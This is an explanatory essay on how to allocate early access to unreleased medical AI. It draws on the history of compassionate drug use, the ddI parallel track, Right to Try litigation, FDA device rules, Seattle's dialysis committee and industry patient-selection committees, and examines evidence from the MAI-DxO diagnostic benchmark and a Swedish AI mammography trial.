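# Allocating early access to powerful medical AI: lessons from compassionate use, lotteries, transplant lists and staged rollout

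## Why early access to medical AI has to be allocated

Medical AI is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as reading scans, proposing diagnoses or recommending treatment. Early access means using it in the care of real patients before its general release, usually while its effect on their health is still unclear. An early-access place is permission for one patient, clinician or hospital to have early access. Somebody has to decide who gets these places, and people in medicine have made comparable decisions for decades. Doctors obtain unapproved drugs for seriously ill patients outside clinical trials (expanded access, or compassionate use), transplant services rank patients for donated organs, and drug companies have drawn lots for medicines in short supply.

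In those cases something physical is scarce. A kidney given to one patient can't be given to another. It isn't obvious why anyone should have to wait for software, since a copy costs almost nothing to make and often little to run. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of running Microsoft's diagnostic system at about 15 cents a case. At that price, a million cases would cost $150,000, less than a typical American physician earns in a year.

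But a patient needs more than a copy of the AI. At least five other things can run short, and these shortages differ a good deal in how real they are and who could end them.

### What runs short when copies are free

Clinicians' time is the first limit on early access. In a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and Jessie Gommers, the trial's first author, stressed in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the results do not support replacing staff with software. The same trial cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, so supervision does not always take more time than the tool saves. But nobody knows a new system's error rate at the start, so clinicians have to check its output closely, and software meant to relieve a shortage of clinicians uses their time before it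 can save any.

Places in regulators' pilots are also limited, because regulators need staff to review how each product performs in use. The ordinary route to market is fairly open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 258 AI medical devices in 2025, most of them through pathways that require no new clinical trial, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Pilot places probably matter most for products that fit the ordinary route poorly, such as a general-purpose model whose uses nobody can list in advance. The US and UK schemes that offer these places are still new.

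Computing power and money are very different constraints for a text-based diagnostic system. The 15 cents covered only the computing. Nori and colleagues estimate that the tests the system ordered cost between about $2,400 and $7,200 a case in its main configurations, with the most accurate version at the top of that range. At the top rate, tests for a million cases would cost about $7 billion, before any treatment. The system need not be the more expensive option, since the doctors in the same study spent $2,963 a case. Computing looks like the weakest of the five reasons to make anyone wait, at least for tools of this kind, though systems that need more computing may be different.

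The difficulty of installing medical AI can also limit early access. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, called a different diagnostic model accurate and "possibly ready for prime time", but said the open question was "how the heck do you introduce it into clinical workflows" so that care improves. Nori and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that diagnostic systems could reach poorer health services because they need little IT. That is plausible for a chat window on a phone, but less so for a tool that has to read patient records or route scans between radiologists. Stanford HAI found that the tools gaining ground in hospitals so far support work clinicians already do, such as writing up notes or predicting sepsis.

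The fifth shortage is deliberate. A company or regulator may cap the number of people exposed to a model while its harms are unknown, because a fault could spread much further than one surgeon's faulty technique. It can harm patients in every hospital that runs the model, on the same day and in the same way.

A cap on early access can limit how many patients are harmed before a danger is found. Suppose a system seriously injures one patient in every thousand, and nobody knows it. Releasing it to a million patients would injure about a thousand of them. With a cap of 3,000 patients, about three would be injured, and there would still be a 95% chance of at least one case (the chance of seeing none is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%). If the injury is recognisable and somebody is looking for it, the other 997,000 patients are spared the risk. A missed cancer is harder to attribute to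 the system, because cancers are also missed without AI. To detect a rise in missed cancers, researchers need a comparison group and far more than 3,000 people.

A staged rollout usually relies on a cap of this sort, and the system goes to more users, or gets more autonomy, only when results from the last step justify it. The cap is also the biggest difference between AI and transplantation. Whoever set it can double it in an afternoon, while a transplant service can encourage donation but can't double the supply of livers overnight. The supply of trained clinicians and capable hospitals falls somewhere in between, since money can slowly increase both.

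Allocating places under a cap mostly means deciding who gets access first. A patient at the back of the queue waits months, whereas a patient passed over for a liver may never get one, though this difference doesn't help someone who will die within those months. The length of the wait also depends partly on who goes first, because the case for lifting the cap rests on their results. Giving a liver to one patient instead of another doesn't bring the next liver any sooner, but choosing first users whose experience teaches little makes everyone else wait longer.

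### High benefit and high uncertainty

Allocating early access is pressing because these systems may be useful but their value is not settled. The hard cases are those where the best estimate is a large benefit but the evidence is also consistent with no benefit or with harm. Two results illustrate this.

In Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, a language model simulates a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis while another questions expensive tests. Nori and colleagues built a test for it from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case opens with two or three sentences about a patient. The system then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A second language model has the case file and releases findings only on request. If the system requests a result that the published case lacks, the second model makes up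 one that fits the rest of the case. A third model compares the diagnosis with the published answer and counts it as correct if treatment would be largely the same.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which appeared in October alongside a paper in *Science*, reports the latest scores. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency-department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

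That is a very large gap, and the emergency cases partly address the worry that the system is only good at diagnosing medical curiosities. But the comparison favors the system in several ways. The physicians were generalists working alone, who in practice might have sent many of these patients to a specialist. Every patient in the journal's cases was also seriously ill, so, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, they could not measure how often the system finds disease that isn't there. A system that tends to diagnose rare illness would do well on such cases but might do real harm in ordinary practice by leading to needless biopsies and scans.

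The result doesn't measure patients' outcomes, since there were no patients. A correct diagnosis helps only if the clinician believes it, the treatment exists and the patient gets it in time. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients would talk to MAI-DxO and researchers would compare its assessments with those of physicians. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported no start date. As described, the study would test the system's accuracy but not its effect on patients' health. Microsoft's evidence is fairly normal for the field. Stanford HAI found that nearly half of clinical AI studies rely on simulated scenarios, and that among FDA-authorised AI devices with any clinical study behind them, only 2.4% had data from a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment.

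The Swedish breast-screening trial is one of the exceptions and provides much stronger evidence. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI sent mammograms it rated low-risk to one radiologist and those it rated high-risk to two, and it marked suspicious areas on the image.

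| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (found between screenings) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.031), and it came without extra false alarms. The result for interval cancers, which surface after a clear mammogram and before the next one, is less clear. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, so a fall in their number would be the better sign that screening had helped. Their rate fell by 12%, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, but that is a difference of eleven women, and the statistical range around it runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Gommers and colleagues showed, as they had set out to, that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, but they did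 not show that it was better. The press text that ecancer carried nonetheless presented the 12% as a plain reduction.

Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but the AI group had 76 more found at screening and only 11 fewer found afterwards. Some of the difference may be luck. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have come to light after the two years of follow-up, or that would never have troubled the woman. Finding the first kind early may save a life, while finding the second kind leads to needless treatment. The trial's results don't yet show how many there were of each. The headline percentage, the share of cancers found at screening, doesn't help because finding more harmless cancers also raises it. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the other group, its share would still have been 78%.

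No one knows whether fewer women die. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, gave an outside opinion in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). He called the fall in interval cancers clinically relevant, which is generous given that range, but described lower mortality only as a potential effect. He also pointed out that the researchers had tested one AI system on one type of machine in one country, and had collected no data on race or ethnicity.

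The trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021, and its full results appeared in January 2026. A good trial of a fairly modest tool thus took almost five years and did not settle the tool's effect on deaths. Holding back a system like MAI-DxO until its effect on survival is certain would mean a long wait, during which newer versions will replace the one on trial. But if it were released to everyone now, the decision would rest on results from simulated patients. The obvious middle course is to give it to some people first and watch what happens, which requires a way of choosing them.

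### Rules for choosing, and four questions

Most of the rules in use are versions or mixtures of six:

- Greatest need: the sickest people, or those with the fewest alternatives, go first.
- Greatest expected benefit: the people whose health the system would probably improve most go first.
- First come, first served: places go in order of application.
- Lottery: chance picks among eligible applicants, with equal odds or, in a weighted lottery, with better odds for some under a published rule.
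- Reserved shares: a fixed part of the places is set aside for a named group, such as rural clinics.
- Ability to pay: places go to whoever meets the price.

Allocating by need and allocating by expected benefit can favor different patients. Patients at a remote clinic with no specialist within a day's travel plausibly have the greatest need of a diagnostic system, and Nori and colleagues mention clinicians in such settings as people who might gain. But if the recommended next step is a CT scan and the clinic has no scanner, the expected benefit may be larger in a city hospital that already has plenty of specialists.

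First come, first served and ability to pay take effect by default when nobody has chosen a rule. If a developer offers a system to any hospital that can install it, the hospitals with money and IT staff will get it first, which is an allocation even if no committee decided on it.

Early-access schemes for drugs, organs and software differ widely, but the same questions apply to all of them. The first is who gets access. Drugs are given to individual patients, but access to AI often goes to a hospital or a clinician, so patients get it because of where they happen to seek care. The second is what the rule for access is, which may be published or may have to be inferred from who got in. The third is who decides. Often several parties do, since a company, a doctor, an ethics board and a regulator may each be able to block a patient's access on their own.

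Lastly, what anyone learns from the early users depends heavily on the allocation rule. The Swedish figures are informative because women were assigned to AI-supported screening at random. If the clinics had instead offered it to women who asked, the gap between 80.5% and 73.8% might have reflected differences between the women, since those who ask may be more likely to have a family history of cancer or to attend screening regularly. This is selection bias, an error that arises when the people who get access differ from those who do not, and adding more patients selected in the same way does not correct it.

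## Expanded access to unapproved drugs, and whether its rules fit AI

Expanded access in the US has several gatekeepers, people or bodies that can each stop a patient from getting an unapproved drug or device by refusing. Most of the procedure developed around drugs, much of it during the AIDS epidemic.

### From telephone calls to the parallel track

From 1962 until the 1980s, a doctor who wanted an experimental drug for a dying patient telephoned the FDA. The National Academy of Sciences' *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS*, a summary of a 1990 conference, reports that the agency's medical officers looked for a willing manufacturer, a willing doctor, a consenting patient and some reason to think the drug was not fraudulent or poisonous. The process was quick, but it worked only for patients whose doctors knew which drugs companies were testing. It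 also let some ineffective or toxic drugs spread to people who weren't desperately ill.

AIDS made the telephone system hard to sustain, because thousands of people might want the same toxic drug at once. But the FDA had already proposed written rules in 1983, and the Reagan administration favored lighter drug regulation, so AIDS and AIDS activists probably sped up the treatment-use rules of May 1987 more than they created them. The rules let a company supply an unapproved drug for a serious or life-threatening illness with no satisfactory alternative treatment. The company needed evidence that the drug was fairly safe and "may be effective", trials under way or finished, and a plan to seek approval that it was actively pursuing.

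By March 1990 the FDA had allowed 18 of these programmes, which had supplied drugs to almost 20,000 patients. Activists still complained that the agency read "may be effective" so strictly that most drugs became available only when they were about to be approved.

Their alternative was the parallel track. ACT UP, a New York protest group with a committee that had taught itself drug development, presented the idea to government researchers in April 1988. Under the plan, people who could not join a trial and had no other treatment could get a drug once it entered phase 2 trials, the first proper tests of whether it works. *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi, 1991) describes how Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's main AIDS research institute, came to support the plan. Fauci had feared that wider access would draw patients away from trials, and the activists responded by proposing to admit only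 people whom no trial could take. He endorsed the plan in June 1989 without warning the FDA.

The first candidate was ddI, a Bristol-Myers drug that looked like a gentler substitute for AZT, then the only approved drug against HIV. Activists wanted it available to anyone willing to take an informed risk, while the company and the FDA wanted a narrow release. They settled on patients with "no other options" and then spent two months negotiating what that meant. In September 1989 the government announced three trials for 2,600 patients. It also announced free ddI for people who could not tolerate AZT or were getting worse on it, provided they were ineligible for the trials or lived too far from one.

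The free programme opened several weeks before the trials did and grew much faster.

| | Expanded access | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Patients by March 1990 | almost 8,000 | about 700 |
| Patients by June 1990 | over 9,000 | about 1,000 |

By 1991 more than 21,000 people had received ddI through expanded access, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS*.

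Nobody settled whether expanded access to ddI drew patients away from the drug's trials. Enrolment in three of the trials fell from 40–60 patients a week to 11 in early June 1990, a Stanford researcher reported in Medtech Insight's *ddI Expanded Access Program May Be Affecting Enrollment*. Bristol-Myers's Stephen Carter attributed much of the fall to a *New York Times* article in March about deaths among expanded-access patients. A government official named Hoth, quoted in the Pink Sheet, said the first six months of enrolment had been as brisk as in any AIDS trial to date. The timing gives Carter's explanation some support, since the free drug had been available for five months before the article appeared. But Levi points out that nobody had set up an independent evaluation, so each side argued from the figures it had.

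The deaths are a good example of selection bias. Expanded access took people whom AZT had failed and people too ill to travel to a trial, and 290 of its almost 8,000 patients had died (3.6%), against 2 of 700 in the trials (0.3%). Nearly all the deaths seemed to come from AIDS itself. Six patients died of pancreatitis, a suspected effect of the drug, five in expanded access and one in the trials. The rate was lower in expanded access, but with only one such death in the trials, the comparison means very little.

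Giving a drug outside a controlled trial can also hide its harms. In the early 1970s doctors gave a drug called IUDR to more than 70 patients with herpes encephalitis, an often fatal brain infection, and specialists came to regard it as the treatment of choice. In a later placebo-controlled trial, 9 of the 12 patients who received IUDR showed signs of serious toxicity, and the National Academy of Sciences reports that an estimated 3 to 5 died from the drug's effects. When most patients are expected to die, doctors can easily mistake deaths from the treatment for deaths from the disease.

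The FDA approved ddI in October 1991. The parallel track became formal policy in April 1992, but by 1998 companies had used it for only one drug, stavudine, which reached about 12,000 patients that way.

### How a request works today

The legal tests are now fairly stable. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening condition and no comparable or satisfactory alternative, the potential benefit must justify the risk, and supplying the product must not interfere with the trials needed for approval. For a single patient and a drug, the procedure in the FDA's *Expanded Access* guidance for doctors runs roughly as follows:

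1. The doctor checks that the patient's condition qualifies, that no approved treatment will do and that the patient can't join a trial.
2. The doctor asks the company for the drug. If the company refuses, the request ends there.
3. If the company agrees, it either runs the programme itself or writes a letter that lets the FDA consult its existing file on the drug.
4. The doctor or company applies to the FDA, which decides whether treatment may proceed.
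5. An ethics board (in US terms, an institutional review board) reviews the treatment plan and the consent form.
6. The doctor obtains consent, treats the patient and reports the results, including side effects.

In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a drug for a single patient by telephone and receive the paperwork afterwards. Two larger tiers cover intermediate-sized groups and widespread treatment use. The agency has generally allowed widespread use only when a drug was well into its trials.

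The FDA allows almost every expanded access request it receives. Its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* show that it allowed 2,362 of 2,398 requests (98.5%) for drugs and biological products in the 2023 fiscal year. Only 56 of the requests were for more than one patient, but they may well account for most of the people treated, since one programme can enrol thousands. Demand can also jump, as it did when single-patient emergency applications for biological products went from 141 in 2019 to 6,292 in 2020, when doctors were seeking convalescent plasma for Covid-19.

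The 98.5% figure leaves out patients whose doctors never asked for the drug and those whom a company turned down, so it does not measure a patient's chance of getting the drug. Drug companies must by law publish their expanded-access policies, but according to *Let It Grow*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, supplying the drug remains voluntary. For most patients, the company is therefore probably a more important gatekeeper than the FDA. Some companies have an outside committee choose between patients.

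Devices have their own rules, which matter more for AI because the FDA treats much medical software as a device. The FDA's *Expanded Access for Medical Devices* sets out three routes.

| Route | Who can use it | FDA permission first? | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency use | A patient in immediate danger, with no time to ask | No | Within 5 days |
| Compassionate use | One patient, or a small group if the device has permission for a clinical study | Yes | Within 45 days |
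| Treatment use | A wider group, during or after a controlled trial of the same use | Yes | Every six months |

Compassionate use covers devices that may help in "diagnosing, monitoring, or treating" a disease. The doctor has to describe the patient protections, which include informed consent, the agreement of the ethics board's chair and an assessment by a doctor who isn't involved in the case. Reviews take 15 days or less on average. In 2023 the FDA received 845 device requests, almost double the number four years earlier, and approved 823 of the 833 it reviewed.

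### The claim to a right of access

All of this treats early access as something a patient may request. In the early 2000s the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, a group of terminally ill patients and their supporters, argued in court that it was something they could demand. The argument went roughly like this:

1. The US Constitution protects some rights that its text does not list, if they are deeply rooted in the nation's history and tradition.
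2. The right to try to save one's own life is one of them.
3. A terminally ill patient with no approved treatment left exercises that right by taking a drug that has passed phase 1, the first round of safety testing.
4. So the government may not forbid it without a compelling reason.

A trial court rejected the claim in 2004, but a divided appeals panel accepted it in May 2006. The full appeals court rejected it 8 to 2 in August 2007, as FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007) recounts. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2008.

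The judges agreed on the first premise but split over how to describe the right in the second. Griffith (2007), writing for the majority, found no tradition of access to experimental drugs that had passed limited safety trials but had not been proved safe and effective. The dissenters thought the case concerned the right to save one's life. In a passage quoted in California Healthline's *Court Denies Terminally Ill Patients Access to Experimental Drugs*, Judge Judith Rogers complained that this right was "left out in the cold" while courts protected rights to marry and to control one's own body.

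The outcome depended almost entirely on how the claim was described. Experimental drugs in the modern sense are too recent to have a deep tradition, so the narrow version was almost bound to lose. The broad version was almost bound to win because hardly anyone denies that people may try to save their own lives.

The third premise looks weaker to me on the facts than the second does on the law.

A phase 1 trial is too small to rule out severe reactions. If none of 20 patients has one, the true rate could still be as high as 17%, the National Academy of Sciences notes. By Levi's figures, about six in ten drugs that pass phase 1 never reach approval. Of every 100 that enter testing, 29 drop out in phase 1, another 39 in phase 2 and 3 to 5 in phase 3. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Court Rejects Terminally Ill Patients' Chance to Live, Upholds FDA Red Tape* objected that the court had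 deferred to the FDA although surveys show that doctors find the agency too slow. Doctors may be right about that, but it doesn't show that a phase 1 drug will help a given patient.

The campaign then moved to legislatures, and by early 2017 more than 30 states had passed "right-to-try" laws. The FDA responded mainly by pointing to its approval rate. FDAnews reported that the agency had allowed 1,741 of 1,757 requests in the 2016 fiscal year. Supporters of the laws could answer that this rate counts only requests from doctors who completed the paperwork.

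The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 lets patients with a life-threatening disease take a drug that has completed phase 1, without review by the FDA or an ethics board, if they have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. The FDA and ethics boards seldom refuse such requests. Drug companies may refuse most often, and the Act still lets them. Its recorded use appears to be small. The FDA's annual summaries have listed only a few drugs a year, though they don't show how many patients took them.

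An earlier version of the bill would have barred the FDA from considering deaths and side effects among these patients. The Act as passed lets the agency consider them when they are critical to judging safety. The more important limit for AI is that the Act covers drugs and biological products but not devices.

### One patient and an unreleased diagnostic model

Suppose a patient has been losing weight and strength for eight months, and specialists, scans and genetic tests have found no cause. The patient's doctor hears that an AI company has an unreleased model that is much better than its public one at difficult diagnoses, and asks to use it.

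The doctor needs to involve the FDA only if the model counts as a device. In 1987 the agency first proposed treating some standalone medical software as devices. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, considers this a category error and compares it to classing methods of peeling potatoes as kitchen appliances. Congress has since excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Roughly, the exclusion applies if the software doesn't analyse medical images and the clinician can check the basis for its advice instead of relying on it. A model that reads scans would almost certainly be a device. One that reads typed notes and lists possible diagnoses with reasons might not be, though it is debatable whether a doctor could check the basis for an answer that every specialist had missed.

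If the model is not a device, the company can give the doctor a login without asking the FDA. The patient would then lose the protections that come with compassionate use, including the outside doctor's assessment and the follow-up report, unless the hospital required something similar. The rest of this example assumes the model is a device.

The seriousness test is the easiest to meet. The rules cover a "disease or condition", and a doctor can document a steep decline without being able to name its cause. It would be harder to show that the illness is *immediately* life-threatening, meaning that death is reasonably likely within months or that the patient will probably die early without prompt treatment. The wider treatment-use route ordinarily allows access before the trials have finished only for illnesses that meet this stricter test. The route therefore opens late, but a diagnostic system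 might do the most good in the second month of illness, when the patient still seems only mildly unwell.

The test of alternatives is harder to apply, because the doctor can already buy access to a capable chatbot. The chatbot may not formally count as an alternative, since its maker probably doesn't sell it as a diagnostic device, but ignoring it seems perverse. A sensible reading would require the doctor to try the public model first, along with any specialist service for undiagnosed illness, and to record what happened. A drug's failure is usually visible because the patient gets worse, but a chatbot that has failed may still offer a confident and plausible diagnosis, so the doctor would have to test its suggestions before concluding that it was no satisfactory alternative. The company would need evidence that the unreleased model was better on cases like this one.

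Under the device rules, the doctor must explain why the probable risk from the device is no greater than the probable risk from the disease. Text on a screen doesn't injure anyone directly, so the risk lies in what people do with it. Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to the benefit, because the journal cases in Microsoft's test had all eventually been solved and this patient's case has not.

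Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 such patients use the model and it names the right disease for 20 of them. Half of those 20 have something treatable, so ten people benefit. If doctors confirm every answer with a biopsy that seriously injures one patient in 50, two people are hurt. If doctors instead treat without confirming, and the treatment seriously harms 15% of those who didn't need it, 12 of the 80 patients with wrong answers are hurt. The model is equally accurate in both cases. Requiring doctors to confirm the diagnosis by an accepted test before treating would improve safety more than a modest gain in accuracy would.

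The patient bears the physical risk of a wrong answer, including the risk that a plausible but false diagnosis ends the search for the true one. The FDA makes the doctor responsible for the patient's care and for reporting. The company supplies the model but doesn't examine the patient, and its share of the blame for a wrong answer is much less clear. The consent form should at least state which of these people will check the answer.

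One patient's use would hardly interfere with a trial, but thousands of uses might, because few people will accept a random chance of getting something they can have by asking. The ddI researchers had the same worry. The device rules partly guard against this. Without permission for a clinical study, a company can supply a device to only one patient per request, and wider treatment use requires a controlled trial that is under way or complete. The FDA can also refuse wider use that impedes enrolment. A company running such a programme may charge only for manufacturing and handling, which might come to cents per patient for a text-based model, so it would have little financial reason to let the programme replace a trial.

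Supervising a single use is feasible, and in some ways easier than supervising a drug. The doctor can save every question and answer, the company can keep the model version fixed, and the uninvolved doctor can read the whole exchange before anyone acts on it. Supervision gets harder as requests increase. The FDA received 845 device requests in 2023, and a popular diagnostic model could plausibly attract that many in a day. The follow-up reports also wouldn't substitute for a trial, because doctors chose the patients and there is no comparison group.

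The company must also agree to provide access, and the FDA can't compel it to. An AI company can't cite a shortage of copies as a reason to refuse, but it may worry about liability, leaks of an unreleased system or headlines like those that followed the ddI deaths. A developer that wants to reach more than a few patients may prefer a pilot such as TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that companies in TEMPO can ask the FDA to waive certain requirements while they collect data.

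So the request could probably succeed if the company agreed, the public models had failed and the doctor promised to confirm any diagnosis before treating. It is unclear whether anyone has obtained AI software this way. There is no case in the FDA's device guidance, and the agency's request figures don't separate software from other devices, so they could include one.

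## Who chooses the patients in dialysis, drug and AI access programmes

A drug company or an AI developer can end a request for early access by saying no, so it matters how such gatekeepers decide. People who disagree about who deserves a scarce treatment may still agree on a fair way of choosing. In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin set out a test for this, which they called "accountability for reasonableness". They had American health insurers in mind, private companies whose refusals could cost patients their lives. The test has four conditions:

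- The decision-maker publishes its rules and the grounds for them.
- The people affected could accept those grounds as relevant.
- People can challenge a decision, and the rules change when new evidence comes in.
- Somebody makes the decision-maker comply.

This means asking whether a gatekeeper publishes its criteria, gives reasons, hears appeals and declares its interests. Daniels and Sabin did not list interests separately, but it is hard to tell whether a gatekeeper's stated reasons are its real ones without knowing what it stands to gain.

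### Seattle's dialysis committee

Until 1960, doctors could keep a patient with permanent kidney failure alive on dialysis for only a few weeks, because each connection to the machine damaged blood vessels. Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, solved the problem with a tube that stayed in the patient's arm. Patients could now live for years, but they needed regular sessions for life, and Seattle's new dialysis centre had room for only a handful.

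The centre chose patients in two steps. A panel of doctors first removed those it considered medically unsuitable. A committee of seven, serving anonymously and without pay, then picked from the rest. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. They had no fixed rule, but weighed age, sex, marital status, dependents, income, education, occupation and emotional stability, along with what they took to be a person's past performance and future potential. Critics came to call these "social worth" criteria.

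The journalist Shana Alexander described the committee in *Life* magazine in November 1962, and many readers were outraged. It became known as the "God committee". *What if some patients are more "important" than others?*, an article on rationing during Covid-19, calls it probably one of the first, unfortunate attempts at an ethics committee. In 1968 the legal scholars David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They suspected that respectable people had been choosing others like themselves.

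Leaving the choice to doctors did not necessarily remove the social criteria. *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, says that nobody knows exactly how the Royal Free Hospital in London chose its first 13 long-term dialysis patients. But Stanley Shaldon, who ran the programme, later said he thought the most suitable patients had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough income. Some of these criteria have a medical rationale, since a patient who can't get to the hospital will do badly on dialysis. But doctors can also use them to judge respectability. An outsider can't tell which way a doctor is using them, so the choice is harder to criticise than one made by a committee like Seattle's.

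Congress ended the American shortage by paying for more dialysis. A law passed in 1972 extended Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, to almost everyone with permanent kidney failure, and coverage began in 1973. *The Grand Challenge of Nephrology* recounts how dialysis programmes opened across the country and the number of patients grew dramatically. Funding could end the shortage because money could buy machines and train nurses, but the law did not settle how patients should have been chosen while dialysis was scarce.

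South African hospitals still have to choose who gets dialysis. Groote Schuur, a state hospital in Cape Town, had 148 ordinary dialysis places during the period covered by *Disparities in dialysis allocation*. Its selection committee included the referring doctor, a social worker, at least two kidney specialists, nurses and the hospital's medical manager. *Use of the 'Accountability for Reasonableness' Approach to Improve Fairness* describes how another team in the same province wrote guidelines based on Daniels and Sabin's test. Kidney patients, lawyers, ethicists and laypeople helped draft them, and the provincial health department adopted them. The guidelines sort patients into three priority groups, mainly by whether they are likely to do well after a kidney transplant, because the service can't afford to keep people on dialysis indefinitely.

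The Western Cape's groups are still weighted by social as well as medical factors, one of the things people disliked about Seattle's system. But the rules are public, patients can appeal, and researchers could audit Groote Schuur's decisions from 2008 to 2012 for differences between Black patients and others, little of which would have been possible in Seattle in 1962.

### Josh Hardy and Chimerix

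Drug companies have usually made these choices with less publicity. But in March 2014, the parents of a seven-year-old boy turned a company's refusal into national news.

Josh Hardy had caught an adenovirus during a bone marrow transplant for leukemia. The virus is usually mild, but his immune system was too weak to fight it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drugmaker reverses course, offers treatment to stricken 7-year-old* (2014). A marketed drug for the infection had led to kidney damage. His doctors at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital recommended brincidofovir, an unapproved antiviral made by a small company called Chimerix. Some evidence suggested that the drug worked against this virus, though much of it was anecdotal, as Thiel (2014) notes in *Did Chimerix, Inc. Set A Bad Example For Biopharma?*

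Chimerix, which was trying to get the drug approved quickly, refused to supply Hardy, citing a lack of time and money. Clinical Leader (2014) reported that supplying him would cost the company $50,000. The family's supporters campaigned on Facebook and Twitter with the hashtag #savejosh. Within days, Chimerix and the FDA had agreed on an open-label trial, in which every patient knowingly gets the drug. The trial had 20 places, and Hardy took the first on 12 March.

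The press disagreed about whether the company had given in. The Los Angeles Times called it a reversal, while BioWorld said Chimerix had held its ground because it had still not opened the "floodgates" to compassionate use. Both descriptions are fair, because the company changed its answer to one family and would admit 19 other patients to the trial, but kept its policy towards everyone else.

Chimerix had a better case for refusing than the campaign acknowledged. When a company with few staff diverts them to individual requests, it can delay a drug's approval, which harms later patients. Chimerix also could not easily give the drug to Hardy and refuse the next child with the same infection. At $50,000 each, treating 20 patients would cost $1 million and treating 1,000 would cost $50 million. The trial was a sensible compromise because it limited the cost and produced some data, but who got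 the drug first had depended on publicity. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, quoted in BioEdge's *Compassionate use on trial*, cautioned at the time against decisions based on emotion.

Hardy survived the infection. BioCentury's *Assessing the path forward for Chimerix's brincidofovir in adenovirus* credits the drug with saving his life. That is plausible, but one recovery is weak evidence. In a later phase III trial, brincidofovir failed to prevent infection with a different virus in transplant patients, and more people died on the drug than on placebo. This doesn't mean it was the wrong drug for Hardy, but in 2014 nobody, including the campaigners, knew how safe it was for people with immune systems like his.

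Most requests get no publicity. Nancy Goodman, whose ten-year-old son was dying of brain cancer, spent months contacting companies, and Nature News' *Fairer way to distribute last-ditch drugs gets real-world trial* (2016) reported that many firms published little or nothing about how to request a drug. Medical Xpress (2019) carried an Associated Press story about a doctor who spent two months on calls and forms to get a drug for one woman with lung cancer. In the same story, Richard Pazdur, a senior FDA official, said that patients in rural areas, inner cities and understaffed community hospitals may be at a disadvantage, and that social media campaigns can make this worse. The FDA also learned little about how many requests companies refused or why, so it could not check how they chose patients.

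The companies' interests are easier to guess. *Factors influencing pharmaceutical companies' decisions to pursue compassionate use programs*, an interview study in the Netherlands, questioned people at ten firms, and six of them named the drug's prospects of marketing authorisation (a regulator's permission to sell it) as a consideration. A company can reasonably consider this, but it has no bearing on which patient needs the drug most.

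### The committee that New York University ran for Janssen

In May 2015 Caplan got a chance to try something better, when Johnson & Johnson, whose drug division was then called Janssen, asked his department at New York University (NYU) to help it handle compassionate use requests. The first drug was daratumumab, for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. Early trials had gone well, the drug was slow to make, and doctors were asking for more than Janssen could spare.

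NYU set up the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee (CompAC) with ten members, who were doctors, bioethicists and patient representatives from the US, the UK, Canada, Poland and Lebanon. None of the patient representatives came from myeloma groups. Caplan, the chair, and his deputy, Alison Bateman-House, were unpaid and had no vote, according to NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee*. About one in four of the people NYU approached declined to serve.

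A patient's doctor applied to Janssen on a standard form. Janssen's medical staff checked requests against criteria fixed in advance and passed the eligible ones to the committee. Before the committee saw a request, the deputy chair removed the patient's name, race, sex and country and the doctor's name, but left in the patient's age and medical history. Three members voted each week, one each for the clinical, ethical and patient perspectives. To prevent lobbying, nobody outside knew who they were until the day before. Janssen then made the final decision and told the doctor.

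Johnson & Johnson's *What is the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee (CompAC)?* gives the numbers for the first 19 months:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| Received by Janssen | 324 |
| Screened out: benefit didn't clearly outweigh risk | 62 |
| Screened out: could join a trial or get another treatment | 56 |
| Screened out: other reasons, such as missing data | 26 |
| Reviewed by the committee | 180 |
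| Recommended by the committee | 163 |
| Approved by Janssen | 165 |

The committee approved 91% of the requests it reviewed. The two extra approvals are probably cases in which it first said no but said what information would change its mind, and Janssen then obtained that information and supplied the drug.

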